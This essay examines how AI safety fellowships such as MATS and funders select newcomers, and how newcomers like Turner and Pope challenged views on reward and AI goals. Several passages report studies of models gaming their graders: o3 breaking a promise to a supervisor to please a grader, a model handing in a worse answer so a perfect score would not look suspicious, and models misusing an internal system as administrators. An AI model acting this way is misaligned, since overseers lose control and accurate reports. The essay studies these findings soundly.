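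MATS already has something close to a comparison group. Of the 30 people who took Nanda's month of training in winter 2023–24, 20 didn't go on to the ten weeks of mentored research. Following all 30 for five years would cost little, but Nanda picked the ten mainly by how well they did in a two-week research sprint, so they would probably have done better than the others even without the mentored research. A fairer test would take applicants whom the mentors can't tell apart and randomly offer some a mentor and others the same money and a month or two at a seminar like AFFINE. If 10% of one group and 20% of the other eventually founded a worthwhile agenda, the organisers would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That total of about 400 is more than three times the number of places MATS offered for summer 2026, and somebody would still have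 to decide which agendas were worthwhile.

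## What fellowships and funders select for

Fellowship organisers and grantmakers have to choose which newcomers to back long before those newcomers have results to judge. Their choices also affect how newcomers think, because someone who needs a mentor or a salary has a reason to become the sort of applicant they pick.

### Mentors choose for their own projects

In winter 2023–24, MATS admitted 15% of its 429 applicants, with rates ranging from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor. Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS let mentors select fellows by their own criteria because it considered them the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. Most mentors set demanding questions and tasks.

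A mentor who chooses applicants for how useful they would be to him this winter has little reason to take one who argues that the mentor's agenda is a dead end, however good the argument. He has even less reason to take one whose idea is unrelated to his work.

MATS defends its demanding selection process by saying that mentors have very little time. In its survey, 95% of mentors said the hours for an additional fellow would come out of their own projects. MATS would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". It also expects most of its impact to come from a few exceptional people, so it wants tests hard enough to identify them, even if they deter some promising applicants.

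Funding was also limited, and MATS allocated places by how much each mentor would gain from one more fellow. An experienced mentor might therefore get four fellows before a newer one got any. This favors agendas that already have senior people, whatever the fellows believe.

For experimental work, MATS also paid CodeSignal to test applicants' general programming ability. MATS could afford to test only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants. Of the fellows it accepted, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants.

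Mentors can disagree a good deal about the same person. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviews with 12 of that cohort's 40 mentors. The applicant was unusually successful, but only five of the 12 accepted them.

Competition has since become much tougher. MATS tells prospective fellows that it takes only about 4–7% of applicants.

### What MATS measured in 2026

MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time for its summer 2026 cohort, and in May it produced short analyses of the results. The analyses are unsigned and read as if a language model wrote much of the text. Their conclusions sometimes don't match the figures they report, so the counts are more trustworthy than the commentary.

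For MATS 10.0, a language model screened the application forms and then scored the applicants who passed. For experimental research, the score was 50% research skills, 35% technical ability and 15% soft skills, according to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* Roughly the top 600 applicants could then apply to particular mentors.

The research half of the score depended on how close the applicant's experience was to the mentors' work. Directly relevant experience counted in full, adjacent experience at 85% and distant experience at 60%. If two applicants both deserve 8 out of 10 for research and 6 for everything else, the one with directly relevant experience gets 7.0 overall and the one with distant experience gets 5.4. Even a perfect technical score would raise the second applicant only to 6.8. The discount makes sense if MATS wants people who can start quickly on a mentor's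 project, but it works against a neuroscientist or linguist who might bring a method that nobody in the field has.

| What MATS says it looks for | What it measured | How this related to selection |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation to reduce the risk from AI | How closely the applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ranking | Applicants whom a mentor wanted outscored the others about 65% of the time |
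| Research potential | Judgment of a hypothetical research direction | Mentors wanted 47% of the top group and 12% of the bottom group |
| Technical aptitude | A programming test | In three earlier cohorts, high scorers were likelier to get in, but mentors didn't rate them higher later |
| Credible references | Whether a reference came from an AI safety organisation | Such applicants were about 12 percentage points likelier to have a mentor want them |

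Asking applicants to rank AI risks puts the most direct pressure on newcomers to defer. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that the programme cares whether people work on AI safety for the right reasons, and scored each applicant from 0 to 100 on how well their order matched a reference order. Somebody who had read what MATS's staff and mentors write could reproduce that order without being able to defend it, while an applicant who had thought hard and reached a different order would lose points. But the score's 65% accuracy is only modestly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss, and the score wasn't part of the formula for experimental research, so it probably kept out few independent thinkers. MATS would still learn more by asking applicants for the reasons behind their order.

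The exercise on a hypothetical research direction comes much closer to testing a person's own view. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 393 applicants' scores on this exercise were almost unrelated to their main scores (a correlation of 0.03), yet predicted mentors' choices about as well as the main scores did. The exercise seems to measure something the forms miss. But mentors apparently saw the results, so some may have chosen people because of their scores, which would make the agreement weaker evidence.

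MATS caught 24 people misusing AI tools on this written test of research taste. They averaged 64.2, while the 55 people in the top group averaged 64.4. Mentors wanted only three of the 24. If a chatbot can match the best applicants, a high score from someone working unsupervised is weak evidence of research taste.

The table may understate how useful the programming test is. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares scores with ratings only for people who got in. Few of them had done badly on the test, so there is little evidence about how low scorers would have fared. Application forms as a whole are not very informative either. According to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, what MATS knew about fellows when they applied accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three successive cohorts.

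Selection also affects which agenda a newcomer defers to. Interpretability mentors put most weight on mathematics and relevant research, while control mentors preferred software engineering and soft skills. Ines, with her statistics degree, would have had a better chance in interpretability whatever she thought of the two agendas. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that 40 of the 108 people who accepted a place got their first choice and 66 got one of their top three. Another 24 joined a group lower on their list, and 18 joined one that wasn't on it, often because they hadn't submitted a list. Some of these groups may have had similar agendas, so fewer people changed direction than these numbers suggest. Still, a fair share of fellows probably spent the summer on an agenda determined by which mentors accepted them.

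### Questions that need an answer of one's own

Some selectors ask applicants to reason. SPAR tells applicants answering a mentor's project questions that strong answers explain why a solution works as well as what it is. It says those who describe an experiment should give its rationale, say what data they expect and how they would interpret them, and explain how the findings would help AI safety. An applicant could paraphrase the mentor for the last of these, but the others require her to work out what a particular experiment would show.

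SPAR asks newcomers for their own views on the daily choices within a project, where they most need them. It doesn't ask them to show that the mentor's agenda is better than the alternatives. Mentors also apply their own criteria, and for technical projects they usually look for coding and machine learning skills and a feel for how models behave.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he gets more emails than he can answer, so he wants people to list their most impressive achievements at the top. He is more interested in someone who made a real contribution to a software library or a paper than in someone who belongs to a well-known lab. A good question about his work also helps, and if a stranger proposes a good extension of a paper, he is willing to teach them if he has time. To propose one, a newcomer has to understand the paper well enough to see what it left out, but she is still extending his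 agenda.

Neel Nanda also tests people by having them do research. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 people, after which he picked some to continue. Fourteen people in his training had failed MATS's central scoring, and mentors, mostly Nanda himself, wanted about eight of them, a far higher share than among applicants generally. Because he had already picked these people once, this shows that his judgment and the central score disagreed, but not which was right. That will depend on the fellows' later work. Still, five weeks of research must reveal more than a form can about whether someone can drop a bad idea or notice a flaw in their own data. The method takes a lot of mentor time, which MATS says it lacks.

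Selectors who have no time for a trial often rely on people they know. Alex Altair, who vetted applicants for the theory group Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to consider someone he already knew. When a stranger applied, he said, "now I have to vet you". This is a reasonable way to save time, and MATS found that references from AI safety organisations predicted its mentors' choices better than any other kind of reference. It also favours newcomers who have already worked with people in the field, and so have had time to pick up those people's assumptions.

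### An idea that no mentor has listed

Someone who wants to study a topic that no MATS mentor works on can still apply. The forms for autumn 2026 require only strong motivation and evidence of technical aptitude or research potential, and MATS calls earlier AI safety experience helpful but optional. At the last stage, though, applicants have to choose among groups of mentors with shared agendas, so they could pursue their own idea at MATS only if one of those mentors agreed to supervise it.

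MATS makes room for unusual agendas when it picks mentors. Rocket and colleagues report that the organisers asked, among other questions, whether each candidate's agenda could bring about a paradigm shift if the field needed one. In a later round, advisors rated prospective mentors out of 10. MATS accepted those who scored 7 or more, and added some who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its advisors shared biases. A newcomer can therefore join an unpopular agenda, as long as a mentor is already pursuing it.

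For autumn 2026, MATS added a founding and field-building track for people who want to launch their own AI safety initiatives. That would suit someone with a plan for an organisation, but less obviously someone who wants two years to work out whether a concept makes sense.

Researchers can also apply for a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has supported independent alignment researchers, once received an application from John Wentworth to continue his research on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would settle on many of the same concepts. The evaluator questioned him about the agenda and published the conversation as *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* so that others could learn about it too. The evaluator began by saying he had generally liked a lot of Wentworth's earlier contributions.

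A long conversation is a good way to judge work that outsiders find hard to follow. The evaluator could keep asking what a claim meant until he understood it or the argument broke down. But Wentworth had years of published work that made the conversation seem worth having. Ines has a master's degree and one probe, and a funder with hundreds of applications couldn't spend an afternoon with every applicant it didn't know.

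A rejected applicant would also have few other funders to turn to. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, and that a small, close group of donors linked to effective altruism pays for much of the field's training, including MATS. Transformer is itself mainly funded by Coefficient Giving, the largest of these donors. When a few funders share advisers and friends, the next funder may consult the same people about an applicant whom the first rejected.

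### One applicant's account

Coordinal Research was a start-up that aimed to automate safety research. A researcher would describe an experiment in a sentence or two, and AI agents would run it and return a record that people could check. Its founder had finished a MATS fellowship in 2024 and left a job as a machine learning engineer to build the company.

In the first half of 2025, the founder and a partner applied to several grantmakers and received no funding. An investor who had turned the founder down earlier then invested $125,000. More than half of that went to computing and contractors, and the founder estimated that the rest would cover two salaries in the San Francisco area for at most six months. Two partnerships ended. In early 2026, the founder spent about $30,000 on computing in a month and raised the system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, from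 0.55 to 1.62, where a reference solution scores 1. Coefficient Giving asked for a budget, and the founder proposed $1 million for a year. It declined in April, citing too little research experience.

The founder concluded that non-profit funding favours research credentials and bets that people already agree on, that there is effectively one big funder to convince, and that waiting six months for a grant decision is hard on people living off savings. But the founder took much of the blame. Funders often want a rough estimate of how far a project would reduce the risk, and the founder had thought such estimates silly and refused to make up numbers. The founder had also shown the product to almost nobody, and a friend who finally tried it couldn't work out how to use it. The founder thought results like the RE-Bench scores should have come six to ten months earlier.

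This account comes from one rejected applicant. Coefficient Giving may have had other reasons for the rejection, and there is no similar accepted applicant to compare with. The decision may also have been right, since the founder acknowledges that AI companies kept releasing tools that replaced parts of the platform. The idea was easy to understand: many people in 2026 wanted to automate safety research, and an outsider could check a benchmark score. So the case is evidence about whether a funder will give a large sum to someone without a research record, but hardly any about whether it would back an idea that is hard to judge.

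### Whether selectors favour legible work

*Legible* work is work that an outsider can easily recognise as progress. Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important alignment problems tend to be illegible, so he expects people who choose them to struggle to find money and mentors. To compensate, he suggests that they also do some work that is more legible. He would rather newcomers admitted that the sacrifice was too great than took a job near the problem and persuaded themselves that they were solving it. He also advises them to notice when the prospect of recognition or funding makes them hope that an idea is good.

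AFFINE's organisers blame short programmes and the pursuit of status for the same pattern. They also expect AI systems to improve fastest at problems with clear specifications and easily checked answers. Newcomers can show results most quickly on those problems, so if the organisers are right, selectors who reward quick results are choosing people for the work that will need people least. MATS's data support this a little. An applicant's machine learning engineering score did not improve predictions of whether a mentor would want them once the other scores were taken into account, and chatbots did very well on the taste test. However, AFFINE's organisers have an interest in this conclusion, because their seminar is built around the work they expect to stay scarce.

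Selectors can answer that favoring legible proposals protects them from many weak ones, since experienced researchers think that most newcomers start with the same few ideas. Suppose a funder gets 100 legible proposals, of which 20 are good, and its reviewers judge each one correctly 80% of the time. They approve 16 good proposals and 16 bad ones, so half of the grants go to good work. The funder also gets 100 illegible proposals, of which five are good, and its reviewers judge these correctly only 60% of the time. They approve three good ones and 38 bad ones, so about 7% of those grants go to good work. The funder should prefer the legible proposals unless a good illegible project is worth about seven times as much as a good legible one.

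Benson-Tilsen would say that a good illegible proposal is worth far more than seven times as much, because he thinks legible work mostly doesn't address the problem. A grantmaker who believes that today's methods may extend to more capable models would say it is worth about the same. So the argument over legibility depends mostly on how hard alignment is, and neither side can settle that for the other. Better reviewing would help in either case. If the reviewers judged 80% of the illegible proposals correctly, they would approve four good ones and 19 bad ones, and a good one would need to be worth only about three times as much. The long conversation with Wentworth was an attempt at that kind of reviewing.

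Nanda would fund nearly everyone who has an agenda. This conflicts with MATS's strict selection less than it seems to, because a grant to work alone uses hardly any mentor time. Wentworth objects that the bets are correlated. In the earlier example, where 15 of 20 newcomers have the same idea, funding all 20 gives a 26% chance of at least one success. Funding only six, the five with different ideas and one of the 15, gives the same chance. At MATS's stipend of $5,000 a month, funding six people would cost $360,000 a year instead of $1.2 million. The funder could spend the difference on looking for people with ideas it hasn't seen.

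That would satisfy part of each argument, since the funder would back ideas it thinks are wrong, as Nanda wants, without funding the same idea many times. MATS does something similar when it takes lower-rated mentors for variety. Selecting for variety is harder with newcomers. The organisers of the contest on eliciting latent knowledge grouped most of the proposals by idea, but the proposals all concerned a single problem that the organisers knew thoroughly. And 15 people who start with the same idea may end up with different ones. If some of them would abandon it within a year for something better, funding only one of them loses part of the benefit Nanda hopes for.

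If a funder pays only one of 15 applicants with the same idea, the other 14 learn that their idea was common, which is useful to know, but they lose a year's income, which may drive them out of the field. The funder could instead give all 15 a three-month grant to find out what is wrong with the idea, then a longer grant to those who come back with a different plan or a good answer to the objections. The founder of Coordinal warned that grants too small for the work can keep people trying without letting them succeed. That is a serious problem for someone building a platform that takes three engineers, and probably a smaller one for a theorist working alone.

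AFFINE's organisers want to offer a fellowship for longer-term thinking. If it attracts nearly as many applicants as MATS, they too will have to choose among people they don't know, without asking for the quick results that they think have misled everyone else.

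## Newcomers who challenged established views

Fellowships and funders mostly back people whose work they can already recognise as good. Yet some ideas that alignment researchers now use came from fairly new people who thought the experts were wrong. Such a challenge can succeed by changing what other researchers work on or believe, or because later evidence supports it. Neither kind of success guarantees the other, since researchers can spend years on a wrong idea or never read a correct one.

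Several of the best-documented challenges involve Alex Turner, who took up alignment in 2018, two years into a doctorate in Oregon, and later published lists of his own mistakes. Most of these challenges concern what goals an AI system has after training. Nobody could settle that question by experiment when he started, but experiments have since begun to provide relevant evidence.

### A penalty for side effects

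In 2018 researchers worried that a robot told to clean a room as fast as possible would smash any vase in its way. They couldn't list everything people value, so some proposed penalising an AI for any large effect, measured by how far it changed the state of the world. Turner, then in his first year of alignment work, thought this was the wrong measure. A bomb changes the world a good deal even in an empty desert, where hardly anyone minds, but in a city it ruins people's lives. He argued that an event has a large impact when it changes somebody's ability to get what they want. His method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an AI for changing its own ability to achieve randomly generated goals.

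Suppose a robot can earn 10 points by a short route that pushes a crate permanently into a corner, or 9 points by a longer route that doesn't. The robot loses points equal to the average drop in its ability to achieve five random goals. Pushing the crate lowers that ability by 5 points for two of the goals and doesn't affect the other three, so the penalty is 2 points. The short route is then worth 8 points, and the robot takes the longer one without being told that crates matter.

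Turner's method worked in tiny grid worlds, then in a large and chaotic game where an AI learned to clear red dots without disturbing fragile green patterns that its reward did not cover. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave the paper on the game a spotlight in 2020. Most programmes would count that as a great success for a doctoral student. But in 2022 Turner called the method pointless for aligning very advanced AI, and in 2024 he explained why. He had expected such AI to grow out of robots and agents trained by trial and error, but developers built it from language models instead. These seldom take a request to tidy a room so literally that they would break the vases.

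His criticism of the old definition was probably sound. But he had accepted the assumption of the people he criticised that this sort of side effect was the problem to solve, and that assumption turned out to matter more.

### Turner's account of his doctorate

Turner defended his thesis in 2022 and published an account of his mistakes over the previous four years, much of it about deference. When a comment by a high-status person confused him, he assumed he had misread it. He studied topology and game theory partly because he felt obliged to know as much as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Shlegeris. He also worried so much about criticism that he avoided claims he couldn't defend in every detail.

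In 2019 Daniel Filan, a fellow researcher, suggested that Turner put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt unready and thought he should read more papers first. He later called this a rationalisation, because nobody ever feels ready for that exercise. He had stayed with theorems because they were comfortable, and he thinks he should have dropped both the side-effect penalty and his later work on power-seeking much sooner.

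Turner gives a small example of what changed. An account of Pavlov's experiments claimed that dogs salivate at the sight of food without learning to. Turner doubted that a genome could specify how to recognise food by sight. After about eight minutes of searching, he found lectures in which Pavlov reported that puppies raised only on milk didn't salivate when they first saw bread or meat. Turner could check this quickly because somebody had already done the experiment, which isn't the case for most large alignment questions.

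Turner's regrets are weaker evidence for early independence than they seem. One reader recalled that when a paper confused them early in their own doctorate, the mistake was usually theirs. The same reader thought Turner's years of caution might have given him the credibility he later relied on. Turner also wrote the account a few months after adopting a new theory that excited him, which may have made his older work look worse to him. He hadn't deferred on everything, either. In 2018 he decided he would rather be expelled than miss an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and he found a new adviser who would let him work on AI safety. Ines has done almost the reverse, deferring on whether to work on AI risk while learning to think for herself about her data.

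### Reward and goals

Many early arguments about AI risk assumed that an AI would pursue whatever objective its programmers gave it, and asked how to choose a safe one. In a 2019 paper on learned optimisation, Evan Hubinger and mostly junior co-authors challenged this assumption. They pointed out that training selects systems that score well on an objective, and that such a system may be pursuing something else. Later experiments confirmed this in small cases. In one often-cited experiment, a game-playing agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Researchers have much less evidence on the paper's more alarming possibility, that a model could behave well in training to protect a goal of its own.

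The paper gave the field its distinction between outer and inner alignment, which within three years had become an established view that Turner challenged. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarises his argument. He described a common plan as writing down very precisely what people want, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. He thought every step added a serious difficulty or an assumption that was unnecessary.

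His reason was a claim from 2022 that reward is not what a trained system aims at. In reinforcement learning, a network takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights. In the simplest version, the change in the weights θ is

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, R is the reward, and α is a small constant. The last term is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more likely. The reward only sets how far they move. Suppose a robot is equally likely to bin a piece of rubbish or leave it, has one adjustable score for each choice, and happens to bin it. If α is 0.4, a reward of 1 raises the chance that it bins the next piece to about 60%, and a reward of 2 raises it to about 69%. The calculation is the same whether or not the robot has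 any idea that rewards exist.

Turner concluded that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot that earns reward for binning rubbish was probably responding to rubbish, so it will probably come to seek out rubbish to bin. He contrasted this with a *reward optimiser*, a system that would reliably choose reward over finishing the task if it could have only one.

Most people in the field learned the standard textbook definition of reinforcement learning, which is learning to maximise a numerical reward. Some arguments for catastrophe held that a capable AI would therefore seize control of whatever delivers its reward. The usual defence of this view is that training selects for high reward and so must produce systems that want it. Turner answered that evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet produced people who use contraception. Selecting for reward also selects for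 any trait that goes along with earning it. If an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for agents that like red things just as strongly as for agents that want reward.

Turner's own research had relied on the view he was attacking. His best-known results on power-seeking treat reward as the agent's goal, and he had spent thousands of hours on this work, including a thesis with 281 theorems. While still a student, he had already said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that maximising an objective was an unnatural way to get safe behaviour. He has since fantasised about retracting one of the power-seeking papers because it might mislead people about real systems.

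Some researchers thought Turner was attacking a mistake that few people made, and one had published a similar point earlier. Others noted that whether a system aims at reward depends on its algorithm, since one that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward does aim at it. Turner had limited his claim to methods that don't plan this way, but one critic later complained that readers forgot the limit and came away believing a broader claim.

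The best reply concerned language models. In 2022 Turner had asked why an agent early in training should think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. A robot trained from scratch probably wouldn't. But a language model has been trained on millions of pages before reinforcement learning starts, some of them about rewards, graders and AI training. Some of its early reasoning may therefore be about what a grader will reward, and training can strengthen that reasoning like any other. Turner had admitted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case, and in 2025 he accepted the objection.

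### The reward claim against later evidence

Models now exploit the tests that score them, and some people take this as proof that Turner was wrong. Rogero (2026) collects many cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On one programming task in 2025, a model exploited its scoring in 80% of attempts, and still did so in 70% when instructed not to "reward hack". In June 2026 the software company Cursor used an AI to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. Cursor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out.

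Turner replies that these are cases of *specification gaming*, in which a system finds an unintended way to satisfy a test, for instance by writing the expected answers into its program, whereas his claim was about systems that want the reward signal itself. He counts only 8 rewrites in 33,000 trials of an experiment where Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. He also warns against reading too much into what models write. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model decides what to answer "to maximize final reward", but the same model uses "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. It could be using "reward" loosely for doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

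A better test has to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour follows. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this by training the model further on invented articles and textbooks, because a capable model might have treated preferences stated in the prompt as a trick. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another on documents in which these preferences were reversed. The difference in behaviour between the two copies shows how far the model follows the grader's preferences.

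The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then can't finish the task without it. They ran each condition about 300 times.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
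|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern also appeared in choices with no moral content, such as which of two ways to write a loop. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership during training. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the gap hardly changed, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient to everyone. But the trend varied from test to test, and safety training might have weakened it.

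Turner has published what would make him concede that his forecast was wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have to produce a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by deceiving whoever assigns it. The o3 results don't meet this standard. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of the model acted to please the grader in about 40% of transcripts, and following a grader's preferences is different from tampering with the grader. Højmark and colleagues do cite one case close to deception, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission and handed in a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Their method can't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or for some further purpose.

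Turner's standard is demanding, though, and a model that breaks promises to please a grader is already a serious problem. The evidence so far supports his account of how training works better than his forecast of what it would produce. If reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, then more training should make a model that already thinks about graders think about them more, and it did. Højmark and colleagues also cite Turner's point that a model can earn high rewards without representing reward at all, so researchers now use his distinction when they test for the reward-seeking he doubted.

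### Pope's argument from human values

Turner credits his change of mind to conversations with Quintin Pope, who was much closer to being a newcomer. When AXRP (2023) interviewed Pope, he was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, applying language-processing methods to biological data.

Many alignment researchers thought human values were a peculiar accident of evolution, so an AI's values would almost certainly be different. They also treated any gap between a system's reward and its eventual goals as a failure to prevent. In 2022 Pope argued that these two beliefs fit together badly. Evolution selected for descendants and gave people a brain that rewards things like sweet food and company, but people grow up to care about friendship or honesty, which differ from those rewards. Every known case of human values therefore came from a learning system whose goals departed from its reward,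 and researchers were trying to rule out the only process that had ever produced such values. Pope thought they should find out which rewards lead to which values, then arrange for an AI's goals to depart from its reward in a good direction.

On AXRP, he compared this to copying a painting. A camera captures the colours better than a second painter would, but it misses the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. If nobody knows which features matter, repeating the process that made the original is safer than measuring its known features. Nobody has a complete list of what people value, so he would rather repeat the process that gives people their values.

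He and Turner developed this into *shard theory*. They proposed that training gives a system many separate influences on its decisions, or shards, each active in certain situations. When a person visits their mother, for example, shyness, tiredness and the memory of the last visit all affect what they do, and they aren't maximising anything. The same would hold for an AI, so it could treat people well without perfect values, as long as enough of its shards favoured human welfare.

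One reader pointed out that people evolved to like sweetness because it signalled calories, then invented sweeteners that have hardly any. A system's values can fit the world in which it learned them but lead to different results once it gains new powers. The reader thought a trained AI would resemble another evolved species more than a human, and people have not been kind to other species. Pope answered that developers train AI on human writing, and that even a modest share of helpful values would avert the worst outcomes. Another critic found the arguments convincing for systems like chatbots. He worried about much stronger optimisation than he thought Turner and his colleagues were imagining, and that objection is hard to test before such systems exist.

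Turner gave Pope's theory about a 5% chance of being a fairly short path to solving alignment. He decided this was enough to stake some of his reputation on publicising it, though he expected to look a little silly. The theory found readers, but Turner didn't enjoy the result. Some people told him that everyone already knew it, and one critic thought it ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents arise from collections of shards. He burned out before he got past the introductory material, and at the end of 2022 he turned to experiments.

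Turner and his collaborators studied a small network that steered a mouse through mazes towards cheese. They predicted that it would have several goals active in different situations, and found them. By subtracting one pattern from the network's internal activity, they made the mouse ignore the cheese. Turner's team then used the same method on a language model, and dozens of papers followed. He also expected that strengthening a model's "truthful mode" in this way would make it more accurate in general. The method raised one version of Google's Gemini's scores on a truthfulness test by more than 10%, but on the next version careful prompting did as well, and his team ended the project. He publicly recorded this as a mistake and as slight evidence against shard theory.

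### Pope against Yudkowsky

In 2023 Pope published a long reply to a podcast in which Yudkowsky argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance at about 5%. He had noticed that optimists tended not to answer the pessimists' specific arguments, so he went through the interview claim by claim.

Yudkowsky argued that training by gradual adjustment can't be relied on to instil a chosen goal, because evolution selected people for genetic fitness and they still invented contraception. Pope replied that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't attach a reward to it. Language models do have concepts of honesty and kindness, because people have written so much about them, and training can reinforce those directly. But language models also have a concept of graders, and Turner later conceded a similar point about reward. So Pope's argument explains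 equally well how training could instil kindness or a wish to please the grader. In the o3 run, which didn't aim at honesty, the model's honesty came to depend heavily on the grader.

Pope answered one of these worries by saying that developers shouldn't reward AIs for bad behaviour. Developers have found that very hard, mainly because they don't always notice the behaviour. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months in 2026, first passing messages through it and later acting as its administrators. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July. It removed their access and continued the training, and within days the models found another way to use the system. Yudkowsky founded the institute that published Rogero's overview, so the overview may favour his side, but it also reports some findings that support Pope. Researchers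 disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often, and ordinary training on human feedback removed some bad behaviour from casual chats, though not from complex tasks.

Pope also rejected the advice to think about AI as a security engineer would. Someone who designs a password system has to assume that an attacker will look for its weakest point, but Pope thought developers face no such opponent when they train a model. By 2026 this was probably his weakest claim, since models were searching for ways around the restrictions on their tests. Pope knew machine learning much better than he knew security, and a reader caught a mistake in the same passage. He had compared swapping parts of a neural network with changing when a password system adds its random extra characters, which are nearly useless if added at the wrong stage.

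On AXRP, Pope went further and doubted that anyone could have a method for giving an AI an arbitrary goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the o3 study on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes three copies of an open model, each trained to favour a different authority (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, each copy followed the authority its trainers had chosen. Training a model to favour one of three authorities is much narrower than giving it an arbitrary goal, but the result suggests that developers have more control than Pope allowed.

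### What the challengers had learned first

| Challenge | Preparation | Effect on other researchers | Evidence by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's side-effect penalty, from 2018 | First year in alignment | A conference spotlight | The expected kind of AI didn't arrive |
| Learned optimisation, 2019 | Mostly junior authors | Gave the field its inner and outer alignment | Main point confirmed in small systems |
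| Turner on reward, 2022 | Four years of proving theorems within the view he attacked | Part of how researchers define reward-seeking | Mechanism supported, forecast in doubt |
| Pope on human values and Yudkowsky, 2022–23 | Doctoral work in language processing | Won over Turner and led to shard theory | Some support in small networks, and several claims weakened |

Turner had worked on alignment for more than four years by 2022, so he was hardly a newcomer. The challenge he made as a beginner was the one that led nowhere. This fits Wentworth's five-year guess, though one career can't confirm it.

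None of these people learned alignment quite the way Ines is learning it, on a project her mentor designed, but they weren't working from first principles either. Turner could say exactly where the argument about reward went wrong because he had built on it for years. Pope, who came from practical machine learning and had no theorems to defend, helped him see the mistake, apparently because he didn't share Turner's assumptions. Their partnership is a fair illustration of the pooling calculations, in which an estimate from someone whose errors differed from the experts' was worth more than another expert's. Pope also needed Turner, whose reputation brought the theory readers. According to MATS's *Team Shard*, Turner, now an independent researcher, still mentors fellows in a group named after the theory.

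Charbel-Raphaël, who is not in the table, may also have been right without having much influence. His 2023 criticism of interpretability looks better now that some of the agenda's leaders have given up on complete reverse-engineering, but Nanda changed direction largely because of his own team's results.

### Challenges that left no record

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, because people remember them for having had an effect. Suppose 15 of the serious challenges newcomers made to established views in the past decade were right. The success rate would be 5% if they made 300 serious challenges in total and 50% if they made 30. If people remember only the 15 successes, a reader can't tell which rate is correct.

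*Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* challenged an established view but had little visible effect. Its author had lived with alignment researchers for a few months and absorbed the standard arguments long before reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book made the author notice how much of the fear rested on one picture of AI, a machine that ruthlessly maximises a fixed score. Bostrom imagined a programmer giving an AI a formal definition of success, which the AI then met in some disastrous way. By the time the essay was written, people described the program they wanted in ordinary language, and models usually understood. The author accepted that AI could still be dangerous for other reasons, but thought that very high estimates of doom came from a time when nobody could easily picture another kind of general intelligence.

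This is close to what Turner and Pope argued, and the author clearly knew the view the essay criticizes. The author also admits to keeping a high estimate of doom partly out of embarrassment and fear of losing standing among friends who shared it. The essay has no comments on GreaterWrong, which mirrors forum posts. Nobody seems to have answered it or built on it, so it would be missing from any collection of famous challenges whether or not it is right.

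Even the recorded failures come mostly from people who succeeded at something else. Turner's mistakes are easy to find because enough people care about his work to read a list of them. A beginner who spent 2018 on a competing side-effect penalty, made no progress and left the field probably published nothing about it.

A programme could collect better evidence with fairly little effort. If MATS also asked fellows in their research plans where they disagreed with their mentors, and how confident they were, someone could check the answers five years later. The records would include fellows who turned out to be wrong and those who had left the field.
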